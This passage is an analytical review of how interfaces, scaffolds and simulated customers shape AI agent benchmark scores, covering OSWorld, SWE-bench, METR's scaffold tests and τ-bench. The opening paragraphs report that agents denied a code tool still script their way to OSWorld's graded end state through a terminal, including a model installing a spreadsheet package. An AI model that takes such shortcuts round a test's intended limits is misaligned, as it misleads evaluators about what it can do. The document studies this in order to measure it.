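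OSWorld's graders check only the final state of the machine, so a task done with a script earns the same credit as one done by clicking. Removing the code-execution tool does not prevent scripting, because an agent that can only click and type can still open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl, a Python package for editing spreadsheets, in a scaffold that gave it no code-execution tool.

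Some of this is ordinary computer use. One OSWorld task is to close a frozen program from the command line. Scripting inflates the score only if someone uses the score to support a claim about operating graphical programs, or about agents that will have no terminal.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results, marks which entries had a separate channel for code or for the accessibility tree (a text description of what is on the screen). Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% with neither. It may still have typed scripts into a terminal window, but by Epoch AI's figures, scripts help on 45% of tasks. Even if the model had completed all of those, it would have needed to complete about three-quarters of the others to reach 86%, whereas a model that scored 45% might have done very little work on the screen.

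This limit is rough because the categories are partly a matter of judgement and OSWorld's maintainers keep revising the tasks. It also doesn't apply to OSWorld 2.0, a separate set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

### The same tasks by screen and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen and command-line access on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Each task had the same goal, starting state and final check under both interfaces. Screen agents could only look, click and type. Command-line agents could change the result only through CLI-Anything, a library of commands for each application. They were instructed not to edit files directly, which was meant to block the kind of shortcut that OSWorld allows.

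Three models ran both ways:

| Model | Passed by screen | Passed by command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

All three models did much worse with commands, and the spread between them shrank from ten points to less than one. An evaluator who had only the command results would have thought the models were equally good. The command runs also used different scaffolds (Codex and Claude Code), so the gaps may not come entirely from the interface.

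Missing commands seem to have caused most of the trouble. One task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in Audacity, an audio editor. All the screen agents did this through the program's menus, but the command library had no reliable way to create the labels. Across all tasks, the library could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. Repairing the gaps raised GPT-5.5's score with commands from 48.2% to 69.3%. The researchers used the final checks to decide what to repair, so they treat 69.3% as a diagnostic upper bound, not a score to expect in practice. The repair left the score on web tasks at 35.3%, and the score on spreadsheet tasks fell from 47.2% to 41.7%.

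Working through the screen also caused failures. In a task to draw a four-page diagram, command agents created the pages, shapes and connectors directly, while screen agents ran out of steps partway through. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step instructions with the menu paths on 176 tasks, its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, though it finished about a fifth faster. Knowing the procedure was apparently not the main obstacle in these tasks, since the agent still had to carry out a long series of screen actions without a mistake.

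*OpenComputer* (2026) also found that agents using the screen had higher pass rates than an agent using commands, on 343 tasks suited to both. The command agent was faster, taking 141 seconds per task against 288 and 622 for the two screen agents. However, the 440-task benchmark started with OpenComputer's tasks, so the two results are not independent.

On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports the opposite result, with all three command agents beating all three screen agents. No screen agent passed more than 11% of the tasks that spanned several apps. But the test used 45 tasks chosen because commands should have an advantage on them. The screen agents also ran on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while at least one command agent used GPT-5.3 Codex. The experiment shows that some phone tasks suit commands very well, but not how much of the gap the interface caused.

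In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model the same operations through either a screen or a text API, so neither interface lacked commands the other had. They wrote programs for four tasks, two about navigating indoor spaces and two about marking objects in 3D scans or video. With the screen, the model scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher than with the API on two of the tasks, and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower on the others.

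Aggarwal and Welleck give no margins of error, and they designed the screens for an agent, so the screens probably had fewer obscure menus than Audacity. Still, the result supports the view that the available operations matter more than whether the model clicks or writes text, at least for a model that reads screens well. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite earlier findings that the gap between screens and APIs has narrowed with successive Claude models.

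### Formats for editing files

Coding agents have a similar problem with text. A model may know how to fix a bug, but it still has to express the change in a form the scaffold can apply. Ordinary code editors suit people who can see a cursor. SWE-agent (2024) is an early example of an interface designed instead for language models, with a set of commands for working on software.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that developers working independently have mostly settled on string replacement, in which the model quotes the exact text to be replaced and then gives the new text. The survey credits the SWE-agent researchers with finding that this is more reliable than line numbers or unified diffs, which list the removed and added lines along with some unchanged lines and the line numbers. Some scaffolds choose the edit format to suit the model, and one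 of them, Aider, has 13 formats.

An edit format can fail even when the edit is correct. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) used a program to write correct edits for 97 cases in each of several formats. All the unified diffs worked, but string replacement failed in 11 cases because the quoted text appeared in more than one place. No language model chose these edits, so the format alone caused the failures.

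Language models tend to have the opposite difficulty. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports a significant drop in accuracy when models write in a format like unified diffs, apparently because the unchanged lines confuse them. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found string replacement the most effective format overall, especially for larger models, partly because the model does not have to predict line numbers. But the best format for most models can work badly for a particular one. In that benchmark, one model scored only 0.54 at applying string replacements, while four others scored 0.94 or more.

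A model that rewrites the whole file doesn't have to specify where the change goes. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found whole-file output more stable overall in Aider. *SWE-Edit* (2026) reports that rewriting is expensive and error-prone for long files, but that string replacement can fail because of a mismatched space.

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Bölük (2026) introduced small bugs into files from React, a JavaScript codebase, and had 16 models repair them with three editing tools. One tool took patches in OpenAI's diff format, and another used string replacement. The third, which Bölük invented, puts a short code next to each line so that the model can refer to a line without copying it. Each model attempted each of 180 tasks three times with each tool. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% to 68.3% when it no longer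 had to write patches.

Bölük tested his own tool on simple bugs in a single codebase, so the advantage of his line codes may not hold elsewhere. The patch format's failure is easier to believe. In the same benchmark, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed, and models from other companies may have had little practice with OpenAI's format. An evaluator who used only that format would have reported that Grok Code Fast 1 could fix almost none of these bugs, when it could fix about two-thirds.

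### Changing one control on a web page

All these comparisons change several things at once. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses mock websites that allow much smaller changes. In one task, the agent buys a train ticket for 4 October 2026. One version of the page has a pop-up calendar where the agent clicks the day. Another has a date box, so the agent must convert the date to the required numeric format. The instruction and the conditions for success are identical. If an agent reliably passes with the calendar and reliably fails with the box, its failures probably don't come from misunderstanding the task.

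The benchmark has 87 such variants, made from 25 original tasks. Of these, 82 change a single setting, though 12 of the 82 only switch the page to a dark colour theme. Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap for each scaffold and control as

Δ = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on their variants

A gap near zero would suggest that the choice of control matters little on average. But the published results pool originals and variants, so they include no value of Δ for any control. Even a large gap might not be due to the control alone, because replacing a calendar with a date box also changes the layout and the number of actions.

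Pooling could also make an agent lose many points for a single weakness, such as struggling with the hotel site. Of the 152 tasks, 45 are hotel searches, and 37 of those are variants of eight originals.

Qwen3.8-27B scored between 73.7% and 76.3% with three scaffolds that gave it a numbered list of the page's elements as well as a screenshot. It scored 48.0% when it had only screenshots and had to point at coordinates. These were single runs and the scaffolds differed in other ways, but the gap of more than 25 points is far larger than any Aggarwal and Welleck found with Gemini models. How much working from a screen lowers a model's score probably depends on the model and on how the page looks.

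### When the interface belongs to the capability

Whether an interface's difficulty is a flaw in a test depends on the claim the test is meant to support. The claim that a model can use a computer is partly about reading screens, finding controls and clicking on them, so the test has to require those things. If the agent completed some tasks by editing spreadsheets with scripts, evaluators should at least report the share of those tasks alongside the score. The screen may be irrelevant to the claim that a model can keep accounts. An evaluator could reasonably give the model the ledger as text and a complete set of functions, since an accountant can know accounting and still be slow with a new program.

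Evaluators have less choice of interface when the claim is about field performance. If the firm's agent will work through a web page, the test should use that page or a close copy, including its awkward date box. If the firm plans to connect the agent through an API, testing with the date box only adds error.

No score can reflect bookkeeping skill alone, because a model always has to receive the accounts and return its answer through some interface. An evaluator can, however, test the same tasks through several interfaces and count a task as within the model's ability if the model succeeds through any of them. For example, a model that fails to label chapters in Audacity using commands but succeeds using the screen evidently knows what a chapter label is.

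This method can overstate a model's ability, though, because each extra interface gives it another attempt. A model with an independent 50% chance of passing each task on each run would pass 75% of tasks at least once in two tries, even if the interfaces made no difference. The fair comparison is with two runs through the same interface.

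## How much of a score comes from the scaffold

Two scaffolds with the same interface can still differ in how much of the history they keep, whether they retry a failed call and when they end a run. Researchers disagree about how much these choices matter compared with the choice of model. The scaffold accounts for most of the variation in scores in one experiment and very little in another.

### Model effect, scaffold effect and interaction

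SWE-bench Verified Mini is a set of 50 tasks in which agents fix problems in real software. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite these scores for it from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison that runs some models in more than one scaffold:

| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
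| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46% | 12% | 29% |
| Mean | 57% | 23% | 40% |

A model's effect is its mean score across scaffolds minus the overall mean of 40. This is +11 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −11 for GPT-5. A scaffold's effect is its mean score across models minus the overall mean. This is +17 for SWE-Agent and −17 for HAL Generalist. The interaction is the difference between a model's score in a scaffold and the sum of the overall mean and both effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68 in SWE-Agent, which equals 40 + 11 + 17. The other three scores also equal their sums, so the interaction is zero.

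Repeated runs of the same combination add a term for chance. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, therefore write:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

When two models run in the same scaffold, their scores include the same overall mean and scaffold effect, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Apart from chance, the remaining gap is the difference between the model effects, which is the same in every scaffold, plus the difference between the interactions, which can vary. So when all models share the same scaffolds, only the interaction can change their true order between scaffolds. Both models in the table lose 34 points in HAL Generalist, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 stays 22 points ahead.

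If GPT-5 had scored 46% in HAL Generalist as well, it would have led by 12 points there and still trailed by 22 points in SWE-Agent. The interaction in each cell would then have been plus or minus 8.5 points.

The scaffold effect doesn't cancel out when the models run in different scaffolds. Someone who compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 in HAL Generalist (34%) with GPT-5 in SWE-Agent (46%) would conclude that GPT-5 is the better model, even though it scores 22 points lower than Claude in each scaffold.

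### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues argue that for an important class of evaluations, the scaffold often matters as much as the model or more. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis and define it using two variances. Harness variance, HV(M), is the variance of model M's score across scaffolds, and model variance, MV(H), is the variance of scores across models in scaffold H. They argue that HV is often about as large as MV or larger, and may be much larger in many of today's evaluations.

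The paper limits its thesis to frontier models of comparable capability on long-horizon tasks, which take many steps of tool use, error recovery and context management.

Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that in this regime the scaffold governs variance more than the model does. This is also the version they offer to test. An experiment that varied both models and scaffolds would falsify it if the average MV were larger than the average HV. The weaker version, worded with "often" and "may", could still be true.

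In one theoretical argument, the scaffold is compared to the controller in a feedback loop. The model receives only the context that the scaffold builds, which includes earlier information and error messages only if the scaffold adds them. According to this argument, the response to errors is therefore a property of the scaffold and does not improve with a better model.

The premises are right, but the conclusion goes too far. A scaffold that offers only a terminal still lets the model run tests and read what failed, and a better model may do this more often. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that runs in which the agent tested its work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, with the scaffold, programming language and run length held constant.

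#### The factorial experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the thesis with a factorial design that paired each of three models with each of three scaffolds. Each pair attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

The minimal scaffold kept the entire history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarised old steps, offered fewer tools and retried temporary failures up to three times. The full scaffold added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state.

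| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average HV was 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the average MV of 2.37. Switching scaffolds reversed which model scored higher in six of the nine possible combinations of two models and two scaffolds from this grid.

Wang, Zhao and Ding prove that the average HV is the variance of the scaffold effects plus that of the interaction, and that the average MV is the variance of the model effects plus that of the interaction. In this grid, the variances are about 16.7 for the scaffold, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction. Most of the variation therefore comes from scaffold effects that move all three models together. The interaction variance is much smaller, but it is three times the model variance, which is why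 the rankings change.

Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the scaffold effect. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one solved task out of 100. If even ten of the tasks had a 50% chance of being solved in each run, all nine pairs of runs would be this close only about 1 time in 500. The ranking changes are less certain, because three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one solved task in 200 attempts.

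A bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). This follows from the thesis's restriction to comparable models, but it also makes a small MV likely before the experiment begins. They acknowledge that "comparable" has no precise definition yet and that leaderboard scores themselves depend on scaffolds. They also do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal.

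#### The gaps on public leaderboards

Zhang and colleagues also cite large gaps between scaffolds on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the spread among the six models. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in a scaffold from its developer, xAI.

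The largest gap Zhang and colleagues cite is nearly 48 points, for o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified Mini. It comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) report 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. Few models ran in both scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The version of the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed has 24 models in 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so only two models can have run in both, although Zhang and colleagues cite gaps for three.

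A gap of 34 percentage points on 50 tasks is a difference of 17 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. But two or three models are too few to show how common such gaps are.

One of their examples is weak evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold. Adding the WarpGrep search tool reportedly raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If both models gained that much, their order could reverse only if they had started within 0.1 points of each other. The reversal could also occur without any interaction if only one of them had the tool.

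Zhang and colleagues point out that different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets. Readers therefore cannot tell from the gaps between public scores which scaffold features cause them.

### Experiments in which the model matters more

Dan and colleagues also used a factorial design, but got very different results. They ran three open-weight models in each of three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, their repaired, 642-task version of SWE-bench Pro. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit.

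| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. The model explained 2.7%, the interaction between model and scaffold 0.4%, and the task 31.7%. The remaining 65% was variation between individual attempts.

The 0.3% is a share of the variance between single attempts, so it is not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures. Single attempts vary mainly because of luck and because some tasks are harder than others, and both affect an average over 642 tasks much less. Of the variance that the model, scaffold and interaction explain together, the scaffold accounts for about 9%, the interaction for 11% and the model for 80%. Calculating HV and MV from the average scores gives a ratio of about 0.22, compared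 with 7.8 in the other experiment.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95.6% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added at most 4.4 points. Inkling's results varied more on the 51 hardest tasks, where it solved 21 in the Pi scaffold and 32 in OpenCode.

The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the scaffold could change tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. Only the largest difference in pass rate was statistically distinguishable from zero. If an evaluator sets a tight token limit, these differences in token use can become differences in score.

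*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks, with 6,627 from 54 benchmarks. Each of its eight models ran both in its developer's own scaffold and in Terminus-2, which works with models from any developer. After adjustment for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

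This does not refute the Binding Constraint Thesis, because the models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6 and some of the benchmarks began as simple question-and-answer tests. The comparison also slightly overstates the effect of the model, since the range across eight models tends to be wider than the range across four scaffolds. If models and scaffolds varied equally, the model range would still be about 1.4 times as large on average, which explains only a small part of the observed ratio of 5.2. The design also provides little evidence about interactions between models and scaffolds. Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, ran only with GPT models and Claude Code only with Claude models, so these results don't show how Codex would perform with Claude models or Claude Code with GPT models.

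### Work that the scaffold does for the model

Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each combination. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in average scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12%, and variation between runs for 18%.

Much of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the agent gave an answer. On tasks that involved clinical calculations or finding facts in long patient histories, the share of questions answered differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw scaffold reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. A low score in that case is weak evidence of whether the model can do the calculation.

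They also built a scaffold in which they could switch off one feature at a time. When they removed the planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B stopped much earlier on web browser tasks, and its success rate fell from 18% to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did just as well without the tool. The tool's effect depends on the model because a reminder of unfinished steps helps only a model that would otherwise give up too soon.

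A scaffold can do so much of a task that the choice of model doesn't affect the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents download trade records from an unreliable mock service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted the same, fully correct data.

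The researchers then made the models do those steps themselves. Claude Fable 5 and three other models still got everything right, but GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. At least some of those failures happened because the model never submitted its records, so the zeros don't show that it made poor decisions about retries or duplicates. Still, the first scaffold could not have distinguished a strong model from a weak one, even with more tasks. Testing with that scaffold would be reasonable for a company that planned to deploy it, though a simple script might work just as well. A script with no language model scored 96.8 on the published leaderboard, against 97.5 for the agents built on Claude and Kimi.

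### Evaluators' scaffolds and developers' scaffolds

An evaluator's scaffold is often a substitute for a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. Developers put a lot of effort into those products, so results from a plainer scaffold might understate what people can achieve with the products.

In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, tested how much the scaffold affects a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals.

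METR estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the time horizons on thousands of random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what would be expected from two equally good scaffolds. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which slightly favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas in METR's tests they worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although no user was present. Token limits don't seem to be the reason, at least for Claude Code, since quadrupling the limit barely changed its result.

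The comparison is reassuring about these two models, but it doesn't rule out moderate differences. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex, and suggests that small changes to how it ran the two products could moderately improve their results. It also saw preliminary signs that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a plain scaffold need not lower a coding agent's score. It tested four models on 58 chains of requests, where each request builds on the code left by the previous one. It compared each model's results in mini-swe-agent, a plain scaffold, with its results in Codex, OpenHands and Pi. Five of the 12 comparisons clearly favoured mini-swe-agent, and the other seven showed no clear difference.

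If a company tests a model in mini-swe-agent but deploys it in another scaffold, these gaps are the errors in its estimate of the model's success. On these tasks, the error would have been zero for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands, but testing in mini-swe-agent would have overestimated GLM-5.3-Flash's success in Codex by 29.3 points.

A model can also score much higher in its developer's scaffold. In the SWE-bench Pro results that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold. METR found no clear advantage from using Claude Code with the same model, so the benefit may depend on the tasks or on the scaffold used for comparison.

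### How many scaffolds a model ranking needs

Suppose an evaluator wants a ranking of models that would hold in scaffolds other than the ones tested. Hardy and colleagues estimate how reliable such a ranking is with this formula:

reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model–task)/t + V(model–scaffold)/s + V(residual)/(t × s)]

Each V is a variance, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V(model) measures the differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. V(model–task) and V(model–scaffold) measure interactions, which arise when a model does particularly well or badly on certain tasks or in certain scaffolds. The residual covers everything else, including chance. Reliability ranges from 0, where the measured differences between models reflect none of the persistent differences, to 1, where they reflect only those.

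The formula has no term for the scaffold effect because the effect cancels under the assumption that every model runs in the same scaffolds. Task difficulty cancels for the same reason.

For example, let V(model), V(model–task) and V(model–scaffold) each be 1, and let the residual be 3.29. Hardy and colleagues use that residual because their statistical model converts pass-or-fail results to log-odds, a scale on which the residual variance is fixed at π²/3. With 100 tasks and one scaffold:

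reliability = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01 + 1 + 0.0329) ≈ 0.49

With four scaffolds, the model–scaffold term falls from 1 to 0.25 and the residual term from 0.0329 to 0.0082, so reliability rises to about 0.79. The table gives the results for some other designs:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
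| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.79 |

With one scaffold, adding tasks cannot raise reliability above 0.50, because it does not reduce the model–scaffold term. An evaluator limited to 100 runs per model would get a much more reliable score by running 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds than by using only one scaffold.

The same results can rank systems very reliably, because differences between scaffolds, and in how well each model fits its scaffold, then count as signal. If the scaffold variance and the scaffold–task interaction variance are also 1, the reliability of a ranking of systems on 100 tasks is 3 ÷ (3 + 5.29/100), or about 0.98.

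Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how far two scaffolds agree about the same models on the same tasks:

inter-scaffold reliability = [V(model) + V(model–task)/t] ÷ [V(model) + V(model–task)/t + V(model–scaffold) + V(residual)/t]

The model–task interaction counts towards agreement here because both scaffolds use the same tasks. A model that happens to suit those tasks will tend to do well with both scaffolds. In the example, inter-scaffold reliability is 1.01 ÷ 2.04, again about 0.49.

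Across the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the reliability of system rankings ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, while that of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Inter-scaffold reliability was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852. These estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so agreement between scaffolds could be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

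When Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks, they could not tell whether models or scaffolds had the larger overall effect. They found better evidence (84% probability) that scaffolds differed more than models in which tasks they suited. Changing the scaffold may therefore change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total score about the same.

Pooling benchmarks also helps evaluators interested in performance across many kinds of task. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

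### Why the studies disagree

The results depend heavily on which models the researchers include. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the ratio of HV to MV is 0.22 with all three models. It rises to about 0.8 without Inkling, the weakest, so the model still matters slightly more than the scaffold. Wang, Zhao and Ding found a similar change in the tasks about long patient histories. The ratio was 0.64 for all five models but 1.45 for the three they reported in most detail, which means the scaffold mattered more than the model among those three.

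This makes the Binding Constraint Thesis hard to test fairly. If "comparable" models are those with nearly equal scores, MV will be small almost by definition, and even minor differences between scaffolds may exceed it. The thesis would be more informative if comparability were measured by something other than scores on similar tasks.

The ratio also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Zhang and colleagues designed their minimal scaffold to lack features that they expected to help. Excluding that scaffold lowers the ratio in their experiment from 7.8 to about 3.3. This is still well above 1, but it better reflects the choice an evaluator would normally face, since few would deliberately use a scaffold that never retries a failed call. A simple scaffold doesn't necessarily lack important features, as the results for mini-swe-agent show.

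Longer tasks give a scaffold more chances to lose information or mishandle an error, though none of these experiments varied task length alone. The limits on a run can matter more than its length. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents in the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix but reached the 50-step limit. Dan and colleagues set no limit on steps and let the models read up to a million tokens of context.

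When Wang, Zhao and Ding capped the input at about 65,000 tokens, switching off summaries of old messages reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success on browser tasks from 44% to about 5%, because the history no longer fitted. With the models' normal input limits, the scaffolds summarised messages in only 2% to 5% of runs, so the feature could not have had much effect.

Tuning can widen the gaps between scaffolds, and how much to allow depends partly on how fully the evaluation is meant to elicit a model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated method that improved a scaffold for GPT-5.4 and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. They also cite a scaffold tuned for one model that did worse with another. If each model runs only in a scaffold tuned for it, some of the gain from tuning will look like an advantage of the model itself.

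Small experiments can also produce large ratios between the scaffold's effect and the model's by chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks from τ-bench, trying each task once per combination. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 26.7 points, and the scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance, compared with 0.8% for the model. But 26.7 points is only four tasks, and the researchers say that the noise in a single trial was about as large as the differences. If all 180 results had been coin flips, the scaffold would still have explained about 1.7% of the variance on average and the model about 1.1%. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that scaffolds matter more than models on τ-bench.

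## Simulated users, replica websites and practice networks

An agent's score also depends on what it interacts with, such as a customer, a website or a network it is attacking. Evaluators usually use substitutes for these too. Most substitutes make tasks easier than they would be in the field, because their builders leave out obstacles, but some have quirks that make tasks harder.

### Language models as customers

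In 2026, two research groups replaced the language model that plays τ-bench's customer with people and kept the same agent and grader.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that plays the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with GPT-4o as the agent. It succeeded in 67.0% of runs when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators rarely vary the customer model, yet doing so changed the agent's success rate by nearly 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, but it may also have seen the benchmark in training, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

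They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth. Each person played the customer in four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer five times on each task, then took three tasks from each possible result, from no successes to five. The agent's average with simulated customers on these 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design, which makes it easy to estimate the substitution error for each group of people:

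| Participants | Success with people | Substitution error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | +10.6 | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | +3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | +6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | +6.3 | 17.6 |

The calibration error in the last column is the average gap between people and simulators across the six difficulty levels, whatever its direction:

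calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulators at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For speakers of Standard American English, the substitution error is close to zero but the calibration error is 11.7 points. The simulated customer was too difficult at some levels and too easy at others, and the errors cancelled out in the average.

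The gap between the two American dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Compared with results from all US participants, the simulations underestimated GPT-4o's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. GPT-4o had never solved the three hard tasks with a simulated customer, but it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people, an error of about −31 percentage points. It had solved each of the three moderate tasks in three of five simulated runs, but it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time, an error of +21 points.

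Part of this pattern would appear even if people and simulators behaved identically, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using the same simulated runs that they then compared with people. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task will fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time. GPT-4o therefore probably failed some of the tasks it never solved through bad luck, and would have scored higher on them in a rerun with the same simulator. Luck is a poor explanation for the 21-point overestimate on moderate tasks. The benchmark's average is about 68%, so tasks that scored 60% should, if anything, score slightly higher on a rerun. That overestimate is better evidence of a real difference between people and simulators, although it comes from only three tasks.

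In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people living in the US with 31 simulators in the role of customer. They used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and all 165 τ-bench tasks, including the 50 about airline bookings. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the 27 general-purpose models used as simulators. With the most favourable one, its success rate was 77.8%, about 14 points higher than with people.

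### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, a person had to return an air purifier with an agent's help. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent's lookup failed, so it asked again, and the person replied with a username. Later, when the agent asked which order the purifier belonged to, the person wasn't sure. The person took eight turns in total.

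GPT-4o played the same customer in three turns. It gave the name and postcode in a full sentence and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. After the agent found the order, GPT-4o confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message.

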